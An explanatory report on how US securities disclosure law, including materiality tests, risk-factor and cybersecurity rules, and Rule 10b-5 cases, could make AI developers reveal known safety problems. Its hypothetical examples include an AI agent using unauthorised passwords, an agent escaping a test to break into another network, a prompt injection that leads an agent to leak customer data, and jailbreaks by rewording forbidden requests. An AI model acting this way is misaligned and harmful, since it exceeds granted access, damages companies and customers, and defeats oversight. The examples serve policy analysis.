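# Securities disclosure law and shareholder proposals as means of AI risk transparency

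## What US securities law asks companies to tell investors

US securities disclosure law requires companies to publish information about themselves when they sell shares to the public, and for as long as the public trades those shares. It also punishes false or misleading statements to investors. A shareholder proposal is a request, usually not binding, that a shareholder puts to a vote at a company's annual meeting, often asking the company to report on some subject. Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which writes and enforces the securities rules, created both to protect investors, long before AI developers sold shares. They are relevant to AI now because most of the leading US developers have shares on a stock exchange. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did not list its shares until November 2026.

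A publicly listed AI developer that knows of a serious safety problem in its models may have to tell investors about it, and anyone can read what it tells them. Whether it has to disclose the problem depends largely on what the law treats as important to an investor.

### The two statutes

The seller of a share knows the business far better than the buyer does. Congress responded by requiring the seller to describe the business and leaving the investor to decide whether to buy. According to the SEC's overview, *The Laws That Govern the Securities Industry*, the Securities Act of 1933 aims to give investors significant information about securities on public sale and to prevent fraud in selling them. The SEC requires this information to be accurate but does not guarantee its accuracy. Investors who lose money can recover some of it if they prove that the disclosure was incomplete or wrong.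 An AI developer may therefore lawfully sell shares in a hazardous business if it describes the hazards properly, and the SEC does not check whether its models are safe.

The 1933 Act applies to sales of securities. A company must register its securities with the SEC before offering them, unless the offering is exempt. One exemption covers private offerings to a limited number of people or institutions, which allows a start-up to raise billions of dollars without a public filing.

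The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 applies to the company itself and continues to apply after the company sells its securities. It created the SEC and let it require regular reports from companies with publicly traded securities. The House report on the bill gave the reason, in a line the Supreme Court later quoted: "There cannot be honest markets without honest publicity." Under the Act, the SEC also wrote Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against fraud in buying or selling securities, which covers both private and listed companies.

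A company can come under the reporting duties without holding a public sale. According to the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024), this happens if it lists on a US exchange, or if it has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with either 2,000 holders of record or 500 holders who are not accredited investors (people and institutions that pass certain tests of wealth, income or expertise). The company may exclude from that count people who received their shares under an employee compensation plan, so it can pay a large staff partly in shares and still stay private.

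### The documents

Five kinds of filing matter for AI developers.

- Form S-1 is the registration statement that a company files before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. It covers the business, the management and the securities on offer, and it includes financial statements that independent accountants have certified. Once SEC staff declare the form effective, the company may sell the shares, and its duty to file regular reports begins, as Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *What are the SEC Periodic Reporting Requirements?* explains.
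- Form 10-K is the annual report. It repeats and updates much of what a registration statement contains, including the risk factors, a section that lists what makes an investment in the company risky. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify the financial information and some of the rest.
- Form 10-Q is the quarterly report, with the same certification. In May 2026 the SEC proposed giving companies the option of a half-yearly report instead, on a new Form 10-S, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026).
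- Form 8-K reports a sudden major event, often within four business days. The examples in the SEC guide come from corporate life: a company signs or ends a major contract, sells a division, changes its auditor or loses a director. None of them concerns how a product behaves.
- The proxy statement goes to shareholders before a meeting and sets out what they will vote on. Whoever asks for their votes, management or a group of shareholders, must disclose all the important facts about the question. Shareholder proposals appear here too, under a rule that the SEC moved to abolish in September 2026, as reported by Beyoud (2026), in *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*.

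Companies submit all of these filings through EDGAR, the SEC's public database, where anyone can read them, including journalists and safety researchers.

### What counts as material

US securities law uses materiality to limit what companies must tell investors. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy or sell shares or how to vote them. Courts take their wording of this test from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976).

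National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and put five of its own people on TSC's ten-member board, which then approved a sale of the whole company to National. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued over omissions from the proxy statement for the shareholder vote. The statement did not mention that National's president now chaired TSC's board. It reported an investment bank's favourable opinion of the deal but omitted a later letter in which the bank put a lower value on part of what TSC's shareholders would receive. The court of appeals ruled for Northway, holding that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

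The U.S. Supreme Court found that threshold too low because managers who feared being sued over every small omission would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". The test it adopted requires a substantial likelihood that the fact would matter to a reasonable shareholder who was choosing how to vote, even if it would not change the vote. The Court also described the test as a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available.

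Shareholders already knew about the 34% stake and the five directors, so the Court could not say that the chairman's identity would obviously have added much to the "total mix" of information. Omitting the bank's letter was a closer question. Holders of TSC's preferred shares could calculate a 27% gain on the exchange from the prices in the proxy statement, while the companies, in their own defence, calculated 19% using the bank's lower valuation and earlier share prices. The Court still declined to rule that the omission was material and left the question for trial. Judges decide materiality without a trial only when reasonable minds could not differ, which makes it hard for a company's lawyers to know in advance what counts as material.

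*TSC* dealt with facts about the present, but much of what an AI developer knows about its models' dangers concerns events that may never happen. The leading case on such events is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, began merger talks with Combustion Engineering in 1976, and during 1977 and 1978 it publicly denied three times that any negotiations were under way. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued under Rule 10b-5.

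Basic argued that merger talks are not material until the two sides agree on price and structure, since most talks fail. The Court rejected that argument and applied the *TSC* test to Rule 10b-5. It held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both the probability that the event will occur and its magnitude for the company. It endorsed Judge Henry Friendly's view, from an earlier case, that news of a possible merger can become material early for a small company because being bought out would end its existence, even though most mergers at that stage are never completed.

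The Court also rejected the court of appeals' reasoning that the talks became material once Basic falsely denied them. A plaintiff has to show that the misrepresented fact mattered, even if the statement about it was false.

The Court has continued to avoid fixed rules for materiality. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug manufacturer argued that reports of harm from a product are material only if they show a statistically significant increase in risk. The Court rejected that threshold, according to a summary by the law firm Proskauer. The ruling is probably the closest Supreme Court precedent for AI safety findings, which often rest on a few alarming test results.

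A company does not have to disclose a fact just because it is material. The U.S. Supreme Court treated the duty to disclose as a separate question in *Basic*, and a company can withhold a material fact if no form requires it and the company's earlier statements are not misleading without it.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion. Its staff discover that the safeguards on one of its models fail under a certain kind of attack. They put at 2% the chance that, within a year, someone will exploit the weakness and cause an event that costs the company 15% of its value through lawsuits, lost customers and new restrictions. The loss would be $150 billion. Multiplied by the probability, it comes to:

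0.02 × $150 billion = $3 billion, or 0.3% of the company's value

*Basic* sets no threshold for this figure. The company's lawyers could point out that a share price often moves by more than 0.3% in a day for no particular reason. An investor could reply that $3 billion is a lot of money, and that the average obscures the size of the possible loss. A 30% chance of losing 1% has the same expected cost, yet few investors would see the two risks as equivalent, and Friendly's remark suggests that a very large loss deserves attention even when it is unlikely. Whether a 2% risk is material remains an open question. If the staff's estimate were 20%, the expected cost would be $30 billion, and it would be hard to argue that investors had no interest in the risk.

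The "total mix" also affects the calculation, because materiality depends on how much a fact adds to what investors already know. If investors already assumed a 2% risk, perhaps because the developer had published its test results, they would learn almost nothing from a further statement. If they had assumed 0.5%, the news would raise their estimate by 1.5 percentage points, which represents an expected cost of $2.25 billion.

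The 2% figure is unreliable because there is no long record of AI disasters from which to calculate it. One competent team might estimate 0.2% and another 10%, which would put the expected cost between $300 million and $15 billion. A developer that would rather not disclose the risk has an obvious reason to favour the lower estimate.

The bigger difficulty is that the test is about what matters to investors, so harm to anyone else counts only to the extent that it hurts the company. Suppose an accident would do $500 billion of damage to the public but cost the developer only 1% of its value, because victims could not trace the harm to its model. At the same 2% chance, shareholders' expected loss is $200 million, or 0.02% of the company's value. By this measure, the accident matters much less to investors than the safeguard failure, even if it would be far worse for the public. Investors may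 care about more than expected loss, such as what hiding a danger reveals about the managers, but a company deciding what to disclose will probably start from its own exposure.

### What counts as a known AI safety problem

A known AI safety problem is a dangerous capability, a failure of control or safeguards, or an incident that the developer has found in its own systems. Three invented cases give the idea:

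- Before release, testers find that a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help.
- A developer learns that users can get instructions for making a weapon by rewording a forbidden request, and its first repair does not hold.
- An AI agent working inside the company uses passwords that nobody gave it, and staff notice a month later.

The word "known" excludes general worries about future models. It also excludes flaws that only outsiders have found, until the developer confirms them. That leaves information the developer has and investors may lack, a gap that disclosure law exists to correct.

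The materiality test is easier to apply to some of these cases than to others. If the agent with the stolen passwords had already damaged a customer's systems and drawn a large lawsuit, much of the cost would be visible and *TSC* would apply fairly directly. The network-breaking model has caused no losses yet, so its importance depends on the probability and magnitude of possible harm. The U.S. Supreme Court judged how likely a merger was by looking for signs of interest at the top of the company, such as board resolutions and instructions to investment bankers. The counterpart for a safety problem would presumably be a briefing to the board or a decision to postpone a release. A finding that stays with a few engineers leaves less evidence of this kind, and the people who draft the company's filings may never hear of it.

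### Which developers have to file

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have filed reports with the SEC for years. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, raised a record $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, and Anthropic broke that record in November by raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Scripps News (2026) put Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion as trading began. Up to a fifth of the shares offered were for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has delayed its offering and remains private.

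Every listed developer files the same forms, but outside shareholders have less influence over votes at Alphabet and Meta, where the founders' shares have extra votes.

| Developer | Listed in December 2026? | Since | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Yes | August 2004, as Google | Forms 10-K, 10-Q and 8-K; proxy statement; Rule 10b-5 |
| Microsoft | Yes | March 1986 | Forms 10-K, 10-Q and 8-K; proxy statement; Rule 10b-5 |
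| Meta | Yes | May 2012, as Facebook | Forms 10-K, 10-Q and 8-K; proxy statement; Rule 10b-5 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Yes | June 2026 | Form S-1 before listing; now Forms 10-K, 10-Q and 8-K, proxy statement and Rule 10b-5 |
| Anthropic | Yes | 19 November 2026 | Form S-1 before listing; now Forms 10-K, 10-Q and 8-K, proxy statement and Rule 10b-5 |
| OpenAI | No | – | Rule 10b-5 when anyone buys or sells its securities; no regular public reports while it stays private and below the shareholder thresholds |

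## The duty to report risks in annual and quarterly filings

No SEC form has a section for AI safety. A known safety problem gets into a regular filing only if it fits a rule that the SEC wrote for another purpose. Most of these rules are in Regulation S-K, which sets out what companies must include in their filings apart from the financial statements. Item 105 covers risk factors, Item 303 covers trends that could change the company's results, and Item 106 covers cybersecurity. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K also requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents quickly.

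### Risk factors

Item 105, reprinted in National Law Review, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it "speculative or risky". Each risk needs its own heading and a concise explanation of how it affects the company. The explanation must be in plain English, according to FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors*. The SEC discourages listing risks that could apply to any company, and a company that lists them anyway must put them at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors". In 2020 the SEC changed the standard from the "most significant" factors to "material" factors, expecting companies to write shorter sections with fewer generic risks.

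Management decides which risks are material, but a finding may never reach the people who draft the filings. The SEC therefore requires listed companies to have procedures for bringing important information to the executives responsible for the filings. In 2021 it enforced this requirement against First American, a title insurer whose security staff had found a flaw that exposed hundreds of millions of document images. When a journalist discovered the flaw months later, the executives who approved the company's public response did not know that staff had already found it. First American paid a penalty of about $490,000. An AI developer whose safety team never shares its test results could face a similar charge, at least if the results were important enough to disclose.

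Item 105 does not require a company to disclose a risk's probability, test results or a list of past incidents. A developer that knows its safeguards fail under a certain attack could write only that they may not always be effective. A court might find that sentence misleading, but under the law of fraud rather than Item 105.

In a 10-Q, a company has to report only material changes to the risk factors in its last 10-K. Alphabet's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026), for the first quarter, refers readers to the annual list and updates it. Microsoft prints a complete section each time. In its *Quarterly Report 10-Q* (2026), for the last three months of 2025, the risk factors run from page 47 to about page 62, so anyone who wants to know whether the AI risks have changed has to compare two long texts.

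### Known trends and uncertainties

Item 303 governs "management's discussion and analysis", the part of a 10-K or 10-Q in which executives explain the company's results. They must describe any known trend, event or uncertainty that is reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue, income or access to cash. The SEC set out a test for this in 1989 and kept it when it revised the item in 2020. Management can leave out an uncertain event if it concludes that the event is not reasonably likely to happen. If management cannot tell, it must assume that the event will happen and disclose it unless a material effect is not reasonably likely. The SEC places the "reasonably likely" threshold between "remote" and "more likely than not", and gives no percentage.

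In the earlier example, a developer worth $1 trillion could lose 15% of its value because its safeguards fail under a certain attack. If its executives accept the staff's estimate of a 2% chance that this happens, they can probably treat it as unlikely and disclose nothing. If the staff's estimates instead run from 1% to 50% and the executives have no good reason to prefer any of them, they must assume that it will happen. A $150 billion loss would plainly be material, so they would have to disclose the risk. Unlike the *Basic* test, this rule therefore favours disclosure when the odds are truly uncertain. A company can still avoid disclosure by settling on a low estimate, and outsiders will seldom see how it chose that estimate.

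Item 303 is also about money, so a safety finding becomes relevant once management can connect it to sales or costs. A developer that held back a model for six months because it was too good at hacking would probably have more to report under this item than one that released a model with a weakness nobody had yet exploited.

### The cybersecurity rules

The SEC adopted Items 106 and 1.05 in July 2023. As Forvis (2023) summarises it, Item 106 requires every 10-K to describe how the company identifies and manages material risks from cybersecurity threats, and how its board and management oversee those risks. The company must also state whether such threats, including earlier incidents, have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to. These requirements apply even in years without an incident.

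AI safety has no equivalent rule, though some people have proposed one. Developers do not have to tell investors how they test their models or who can stop a release. Google publishes some of this information anyway, outside Alphabet's filings. Its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) explains that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves model releases. An "AGI Futures Council" of senior managers and Alphabet directors complements these reviews.

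The shortest deadline is in Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which requires a company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material. The report must give the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, as Hunton's *An Update on SEC Cybersecurity Reporting* explains. The company may determine that an incident is material well after discovering it. However, it must decide "without unreasonable delay" and cannot postpone the report because an investigation is still under way, according to Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure*. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity* adds that the company should leave out technical details that would hinder a repair. The US attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

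Microsoft used the rule soon after it took effect. On Friday 12 January 2024, it detected that hackers linked to a foreign state had been getting into its email accounts since November. It filed its 8-K on Friday 19 January, four business days later, since Monday was a public holiday. It used Item 1.05 even though it had not concluded that the attack was material.

Other companies did the same, and in May 2024 the SEC's director of corporation finance urged them to keep Item 1.05 for material incidents, as Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity* reports. Companies can voluntarily report other incidents under Item 8.01. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed a new incident since April 2024, 15 under Item 1.05 and 26 under Item 8.01.

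### Which AI incidents require an 8-K

The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. The definition covers systems the company uses as well as those it owns, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues Final Rule on Cybersecurity*, so a breach at a rented data centre can qualify. When the SEC adopted the rule, it added that an accident can be an unauthorized occurrence. This matters for AI agents, which can access systems they should not, even when no attacker is directing them.

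The table applies the definition to some invented incidents. It assumes in each case that the consequences for the company are material.

| Incident | Does Item 1.05 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers copy the weights of an unreleased model (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Yes | Outsiders took valuable information from the company's systems |
| An attacker hides instructions in a document, and the developer's own AI agent follows them and sends out customer data | Yes | Customer data left the company's systems without permission |
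| An AI agent inside the company uses passwords that nobody gave it to read confidential files | Probably | The access was unauthorised, although no outsider was involved |
| An agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's network | Probably not, unless it also endangered the developer's own systems | The damage is to someone else's systems; the other company may have to file if it is listed |
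| A customer with an ordinary account uses the model to attack a hospital | No | The developer's systems worked normally |
| Users get weapon-making instructions by rewording a forbidden request | No | Nobody broke into a system or reached protected information |
| Testers find before release that a model can break into a well-defended network | No | Nothing has happened yet outside the test |

The rule concerns the company's own systems and data, so it mostly misses cases in which the company's model is a danger to other people. It also covers only material incidents. If the agent with the passwords read some files and did no damage, the developer could reasonably decide that investors would not care. The developer could still report any of these incidents voluntarily under Item 8.01.

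### What Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta wrote

Because the 8-K rule covers so few AI incidents, a safety problem is most likely to appear in the annual report's risk factors. All three companies discuss AI at length there, and much of that discussion is about whether it will make them money.

Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026), for the year 2025, introduces the company's frontier models in a risk factor about competition, which warns that equipment may be scarce or expensive and that rivals may build better products. A risk factor on new investments comes closer to safety, with a sentence saying that new products, "including those that use AI", raise ethical, technological, legal and other challenges that could harm Alphabet's brands and demand for its products. Alphabet used almost the same sentence in its 10-K for 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out, although its models have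 changed greatly since then.

Microsoft is somewhat more specific in its 10-K for the year to June 2026. It warns that customers or malicious actors may use its AI products for fraudulent or unlawful purposes and that its efforts to prevent this may fail. In discussing its own security, it adds that its growing use of AI, including autonomous agents, may give attackers new ways in. The corresponding passage two years earlier mentioned generative AI models but not agents, so Microsoft does update its wording as the technology changes. It does not say whether any such misuse or attack involving an agent has already happened.

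Meta gave a longer list of possible harms in its 10-K for 2024. It wrote that its generative AI work exposed it to risks including harmful or illegal content, misinformation, deepfakes, bias, copyright infringement, privacy violations and weak cybersecurity. Investors could learn from this list which kinds of lawsuit to expect, but not which of the problems Meta had found in its own models or how serious they were.

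None of these passages names an AI model, a test result or an AI incident. Microsoft's account of the email attack, a few paragraphs from its warning about agents, is much more concrete. The company gives the date the attack began and says that the attackers guessed the password of an old test account, reached some of its source code and could use what they took to try again. Microsoft had already disclosed the attack in its 8-K and had little to gain by being vague later. One case proves little, but it suggests that a duty to report incidents quickly can also make annual reports more informative.

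Companies have some good reasons to be vague. A detailed description of a weakness can help attackers, and Microsoft tells investors that its openness about cyberattacks may have led nation-states to attack it more. The risk of helping attackers is a stronger reason for vagueness when the company has not yet fixed the weakness.

### What Google had already published

Alphabet's 10-K is also less specific than the safety documents Google had already published. In August 2025, Google released a model card, a short technical description with safety test results, for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google reported in it that the model had enough technical knowledge of some stages of making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to reach an early-warning threshold in Google's safety framework. Google had not established that the model had crossed the more serious threshold for a dangerous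 capability, and it took precautions while it tested further.

This finding fits the definition of a known AI safety problem, but the 10-K's risk factors on competition and on new investments, where Alphabet discusses its models, do not mention it. An investor who read only those passages would learn that AI raises "technological" challenges, but not that a specific model had come close to a specific danger, as the model card reports. Alphabet also states in the 10-K that information on its websites is not part of the report.

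Alphabet's lawyers could defend the omission. The finding was public, so it was already part of the "total mix". It is also hard to say how it would have affected Alphabet's revenue, which comes mostly from advertising. Both arguments are reasonable. But the more a developer publishes voluntarily, the less it has to put in its filings, and if it later stops publishing, the old filings give no baseline for comparison. For now, the model cards are a better source of safety findings about Google's models than the filings are.

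### How common and how generic AI warnings are

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues used keywords to search for AI risk disclosures in more than 30,000 10-Ks filed by over 7,000 companies over five years. The share of companies that mentioned an AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often, and increasingly mentioned cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI systems. The researchers judged many disclosures generic or short of detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

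The Conference Board, a business research group, found in *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025) that 72% of the large companies in the S&P 500 share index disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Companies most often mentioned damage to their reputation (38%), and 20% mentioned cybersecurity.

These figures show how quickly AI warnings have spread, but they are a poor measure of how much investors learn from them. A retailer worried about an embarrassing chatbot counts the same as a developer that has found a dangerous capability. Part of the increase must come from companies adopting AI, and some probably comes from lawyers copying the warning from a competitor's filing. The spread also creates a problem under Item 105. If nearly three-quarters of large companies report an AI risk, it starts to look like one that applies to every company, the kind the SEC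 wants to see less of.

### Changes proposed in 2026

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins wants to limit companies' disclosures to material information. In January 2026 he opened a review of Regulation S-K with that aim and asked for comments by 13 April (Atkins, *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). In a February speech, he said that when the SEC extended risk factors to annual and quarterly reports in 2005, it expected two or three pages, but the section has since become one of the longest in the 10-K (Foley & Lardner, *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*, 2026). Atkins blamed the fear of lawsuits. He argued that companies could focus on the risks particular to them if they did not have to list "nearly every conceivable contingency" (Bloomberg Law, *SEC's Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures*, 2026).

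He suggested that the SEC could publish a standard set of baseline risks, so that companies would not have to repeat them, and could create a safe harbour (protection from liability) for companies that leave out certain widely shared risks. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* describes the reactions. The US Chamber of Commerce wants a safe harbour for events that would affect most companies. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, replied that even when many companies share a risk, investors need to know how exposed each one is and how it plans to respond.

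The Norwegian argument is especially strong for AI. A general statement that AI systems can fail or be misused would fit easily into a list of baseline risks, and few readers would miss it if a retailer left it out of its 10-K. An AI developer's exposure is very different, because it builds the systems and knows their test results. If the safe harbour covered AI risk in general, a developer might use it to justify silence about a specific weakness. Limiting it to risks that most companies share could remove some of the boilerplate and make specific warnings easier to find.

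It might also change very little. Companies rely on detailed risk factors as a defence when investors sue, as Corporate Compliance Insights points out, and most kept their long lists after the 2020 amendment meant to shorten them.

By early December 2026, Atkins's ideas about risk factors had not become a rule. The changes to Regulation S-K that the SEC proposed on 13 November concern executive pay, and the list of amended items in the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not include Items 105, 106 or 303. A proposal from May would let about 81% of listed companies disclose less and raise the threshold for the largest category of company to $2 billion, according to RegAlert's *SEC Proposes Transformative Reforms to Help Public Companies Conduct Registered Offerings* (2026). Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are hundreds of times larger than that. The change would matter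 more for small AI companies, since the SEC already lets the smallest listed companies omit risk factors from their annual reports.

The proposal to replace quarterly reports with half-yearly ones could affect the big developers directly. The new Form 10-S would require the same types of disclosure as Form 10-Q but cover six months (Cohen, Downes and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*). In July, Almazora (2026) reported in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* that groups representing investment advisers, financial planners and analysts oppose the idea and warn of wider information gaps. It was still a proposal on 24 November, when Schrand, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argued in *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

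Half-yearly reporting would mainly delay the disclosure of safety problems. Suppose a developer whose financial year ends in December discovers in mid-August that a model's safeguards do not work, and decides that this materially changes its risk factors. Under the present rules, it would have to update them in its next 10-Q, around the start of November. If it had chosen half-yearly reports, the update could wait for the 10-K in February. The 8-K rule would require earlier disclosure only if someone had also compromised the company's own systems or data.

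## When a risk warning or a safety claim becomes misleading

The anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, sometimes prohibits a developer from describing a known weakness in its safeguards as a problem that might arise one day, which Item 105 does not. Rule 10b-5 covers SEC filings, and it also covers interviews, blog posts and testimony to Congress if investors are likely to take notice of them. Investors can sue under the rule themselves.

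### What investors have to prove

Part (b) of the rule makes it unlawful to state a material fact falsely, or to leave out a material fact that investors need in order not to be misled by what the company has said. Judge Ikuta (2021), in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*, lists what investors must prove when they sue. Slightly rearranged, the elements are:

- A misstatement or a half-truth. A half-truth is a statement that misleads because it leaves out a fact needed to understand it correctly.
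- Materiality, under the "total mix" test from *TSC* and *Basic*.
- Intent or recklessness, which lawyers call scienter. Carelessness is not enough. In the federal courts of the western states, recklessness means an extreme departure from ordinary care, with a danger of misleading investors so obvious that the speaker must have known of it.
- Reliance, in connection with buying or selling shares. Few investors read a 10-K, so in *Basic* the Supreme Court let courts presume that anyone who buys at the market price relies on the public statements reflected in it. The company can rebut this by showing that its statement had no effect on the price.
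- A loss caused by the truth coming out. A fall in the share price for some other reason does not count.

Intent is often the hardest element to establish early on. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires the complaint to state specific facts that make fraud at least as plausible as any innocent explanation. Investors normally have to meet this standard before they can demand the company's internal documents, so to sue over a hidden test result, they would already need to have heard about it, for example from a whistleblower or a journalist. They also have no loss to claim for until the result becomes public. Private lawsuits under Rule 10b-5 are therefore a poor way to discover a safety problem, but they can still deter a company from hiding one if its executives think the truth will come out anyway.

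Unlike private plaintiffs, the SEC can demand documents before it sues and does not have to prove that anyone relied on a statement or lost money.

### Silence and half-truths

The leading case on silence is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A subsidiary of Macquarie stored fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016 a United Nations agency capped the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020, which threatened the business of storing higher-sulphur fuel. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for the oil had declined, and its share price fell by 41%.

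Moab, an investor, argued that Item 303 required Macquarie to disclose the cap as a known trend, and that the failure to do so was enough for a fraud claim. The Court unanimously disagreed. Part (b) of Rule 10b-5 does not cover a "pure omission", in which a company says nothing and the circumstances give its silence no special meaning, even if an SEC form requires the missing information. Investors must identify something the company said and show that the omission made it misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor illustrated the difference by comparing a child who does not tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them that he had dessert.

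The SEC can still punish a company for breaking Item 303 itself, and Congress set a stricter standard for the registration statement in a first offering. Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split and Holds Pure Omissions Outside Reach* notes that the Court did not explain what counts as a "statement made" or when a half-truth misleads. The Court also did not decide whether parts (a) and (c) of Rule 10b-5, which deal with fraudulent schemes, apply to pure omissions.

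So investors can sue a developer under part (b) for hiding a dangerous capability only if it has said something related to that capability. Two cases from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Washington and other western states, show that it may not need to have said much. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic are all headquartered in those states.

### The Google+ memo

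In March 2018 Google discovered a bug in its social network, Google+, that for three years had let outside developers collect profile data users had marked as private. Google kept only two weeks of the relevant logs, so it could only estimate that the bug had exposed hundreds of thousands of users. More than 100 of its staff worked on the problem. They found other weaknesses but did not establish how much damage the bug had done.

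Google's legal and policy staff described all this in a memo to senior executives, just after journalists revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from Facebook. The staff warned that disclosure would probably bring "immediate regulatory interest" and almost guarantee that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would have to testify before Congress. According to the investors' complaint, Pichai approved a plan to avoid disclosure.

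Alphabet's most recent 10-K had warned that privacy concerns "could" damage its reputation and results. In its 10-Q of 23 April, the company referred readers to the 10-K's risk factors and said there had been no material changes to them. It repeated this in July. In October the *Wall Street Journal* published the Google+ story, and Alphabet's shares fell by about $76 each over three days. Some of the fall was unrelated to Google+, since the biggest drop came on a day when the whole US market fell sharply.

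Rhode Island's public pension fund sued. A district judge dismissed the case, but in 2021 the Ninth Circuit revived the claims about the two 10-Qs. Judge Ikuta reasoned that a warning about what "could" happen misleads investors if the company knows it has already happened. Alphabet replied that it had fixed the bug before filing either report. She answered that the fix did not remove the bug's consequences for a business that depended on users' trust, and that the memo covered other weaknesses too. Alphabet also argued that the bug had exposed no financial or medical data and that the company's finances were healthy, but she answered that a security failure can matter to investors before it costs the company money.

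The complaint did not directly allege that Larry Page, Alphabet's chief executive, had read the memo. The court inferred that he knew because Pichai reported to him, the two had together approved a plan to close Google+, and it was not plausible that Pichai had hidden something so serious from him. The investors also did not have to show that executives had sold shares while they kept the secret.

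*Hypothetical Risk Factors* (2021), a post for securities lawyers, uses the Alphabet case to warn about quarterly reports. The risk was hypothetical when Alphabet filed its 10-K but real by the time it filed the 10-Qs. A developer whose testers find a serious problem in March could make the same mistake in an April filing by including the routine statement that its risk factors have not materially changed.

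In February 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million, about four days of its 2018 profit, to settle the lawsuit without admitting wrongdoing. The ruling shows what investors need to allege, but the case never went to trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

### Facebook and the risk that had already happened

The Ninth Circuit's final opinion in *In re Facebook Securities Litigation*, from December 2023, concerns the Cambridge Analytica scandal. An academic used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data on more than 30 million people, most of whom had not agreed to this, and shared the data with the consultancy. According to the complaint, Facebook employees raised concerns in September 2015, and that December an executive told Cambridge Analytica that it had broken Facebook's rules.

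In its February 2017 10-K, Facebook warned that improper access to user data "could" harm its business and reputation. The full story of Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook user data became public in March 2018. Within a week, Facebook's shares had fallen almost 18%, a loss of more than $100 billion.

The majority in the Facebook case found that the company's risk warning could mislead investors because it presented improper access to data as purely hypothetical when it had already occurred. The majority did not think it mattered that nobody yet knew how much harm would follow, or that Facebook, unlike Google, had no internal memo predicting the consequences. Facebook did have a better argument than Alphabet, because it had warned about harm to its business, and in February 2017 nobody could show that the business had suffered any. Judge Patrick Bumatay accepted this argument in his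 dissent and added that Facebook had never claimed to be free of breaches.

*Facebook* is the more important of the two rulings for AI developers because many of the safety problems they know about have not yet harmed their business. Under that ruling, a warning that something "could" happen can be misleading even before the company suffers any harm, although investors must still have lost money themselves to sue.

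The investors lost on another point, a Facebook spokesperson's statement to journalists in March 2017 that the company's investigation had not found any wrongdoing. The court ruled that the investors had shown only that the spokesperson should have known better, which is negligence and not fraud. A press officer at an AI company who assures reporters that a model is safe, without having heard about the latest tests, would probably be protected too.

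### What has happened since

The Supreme Court agreed to review the risk-factor ruling and heard argument in November 2024. Later that month it dismissed the case as "improvidently granted", meaning the justices decided they should not have taken it (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Stuck With Part of Investors’ Cambridge Analytica Lawsuit*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit's decision therefore stands.

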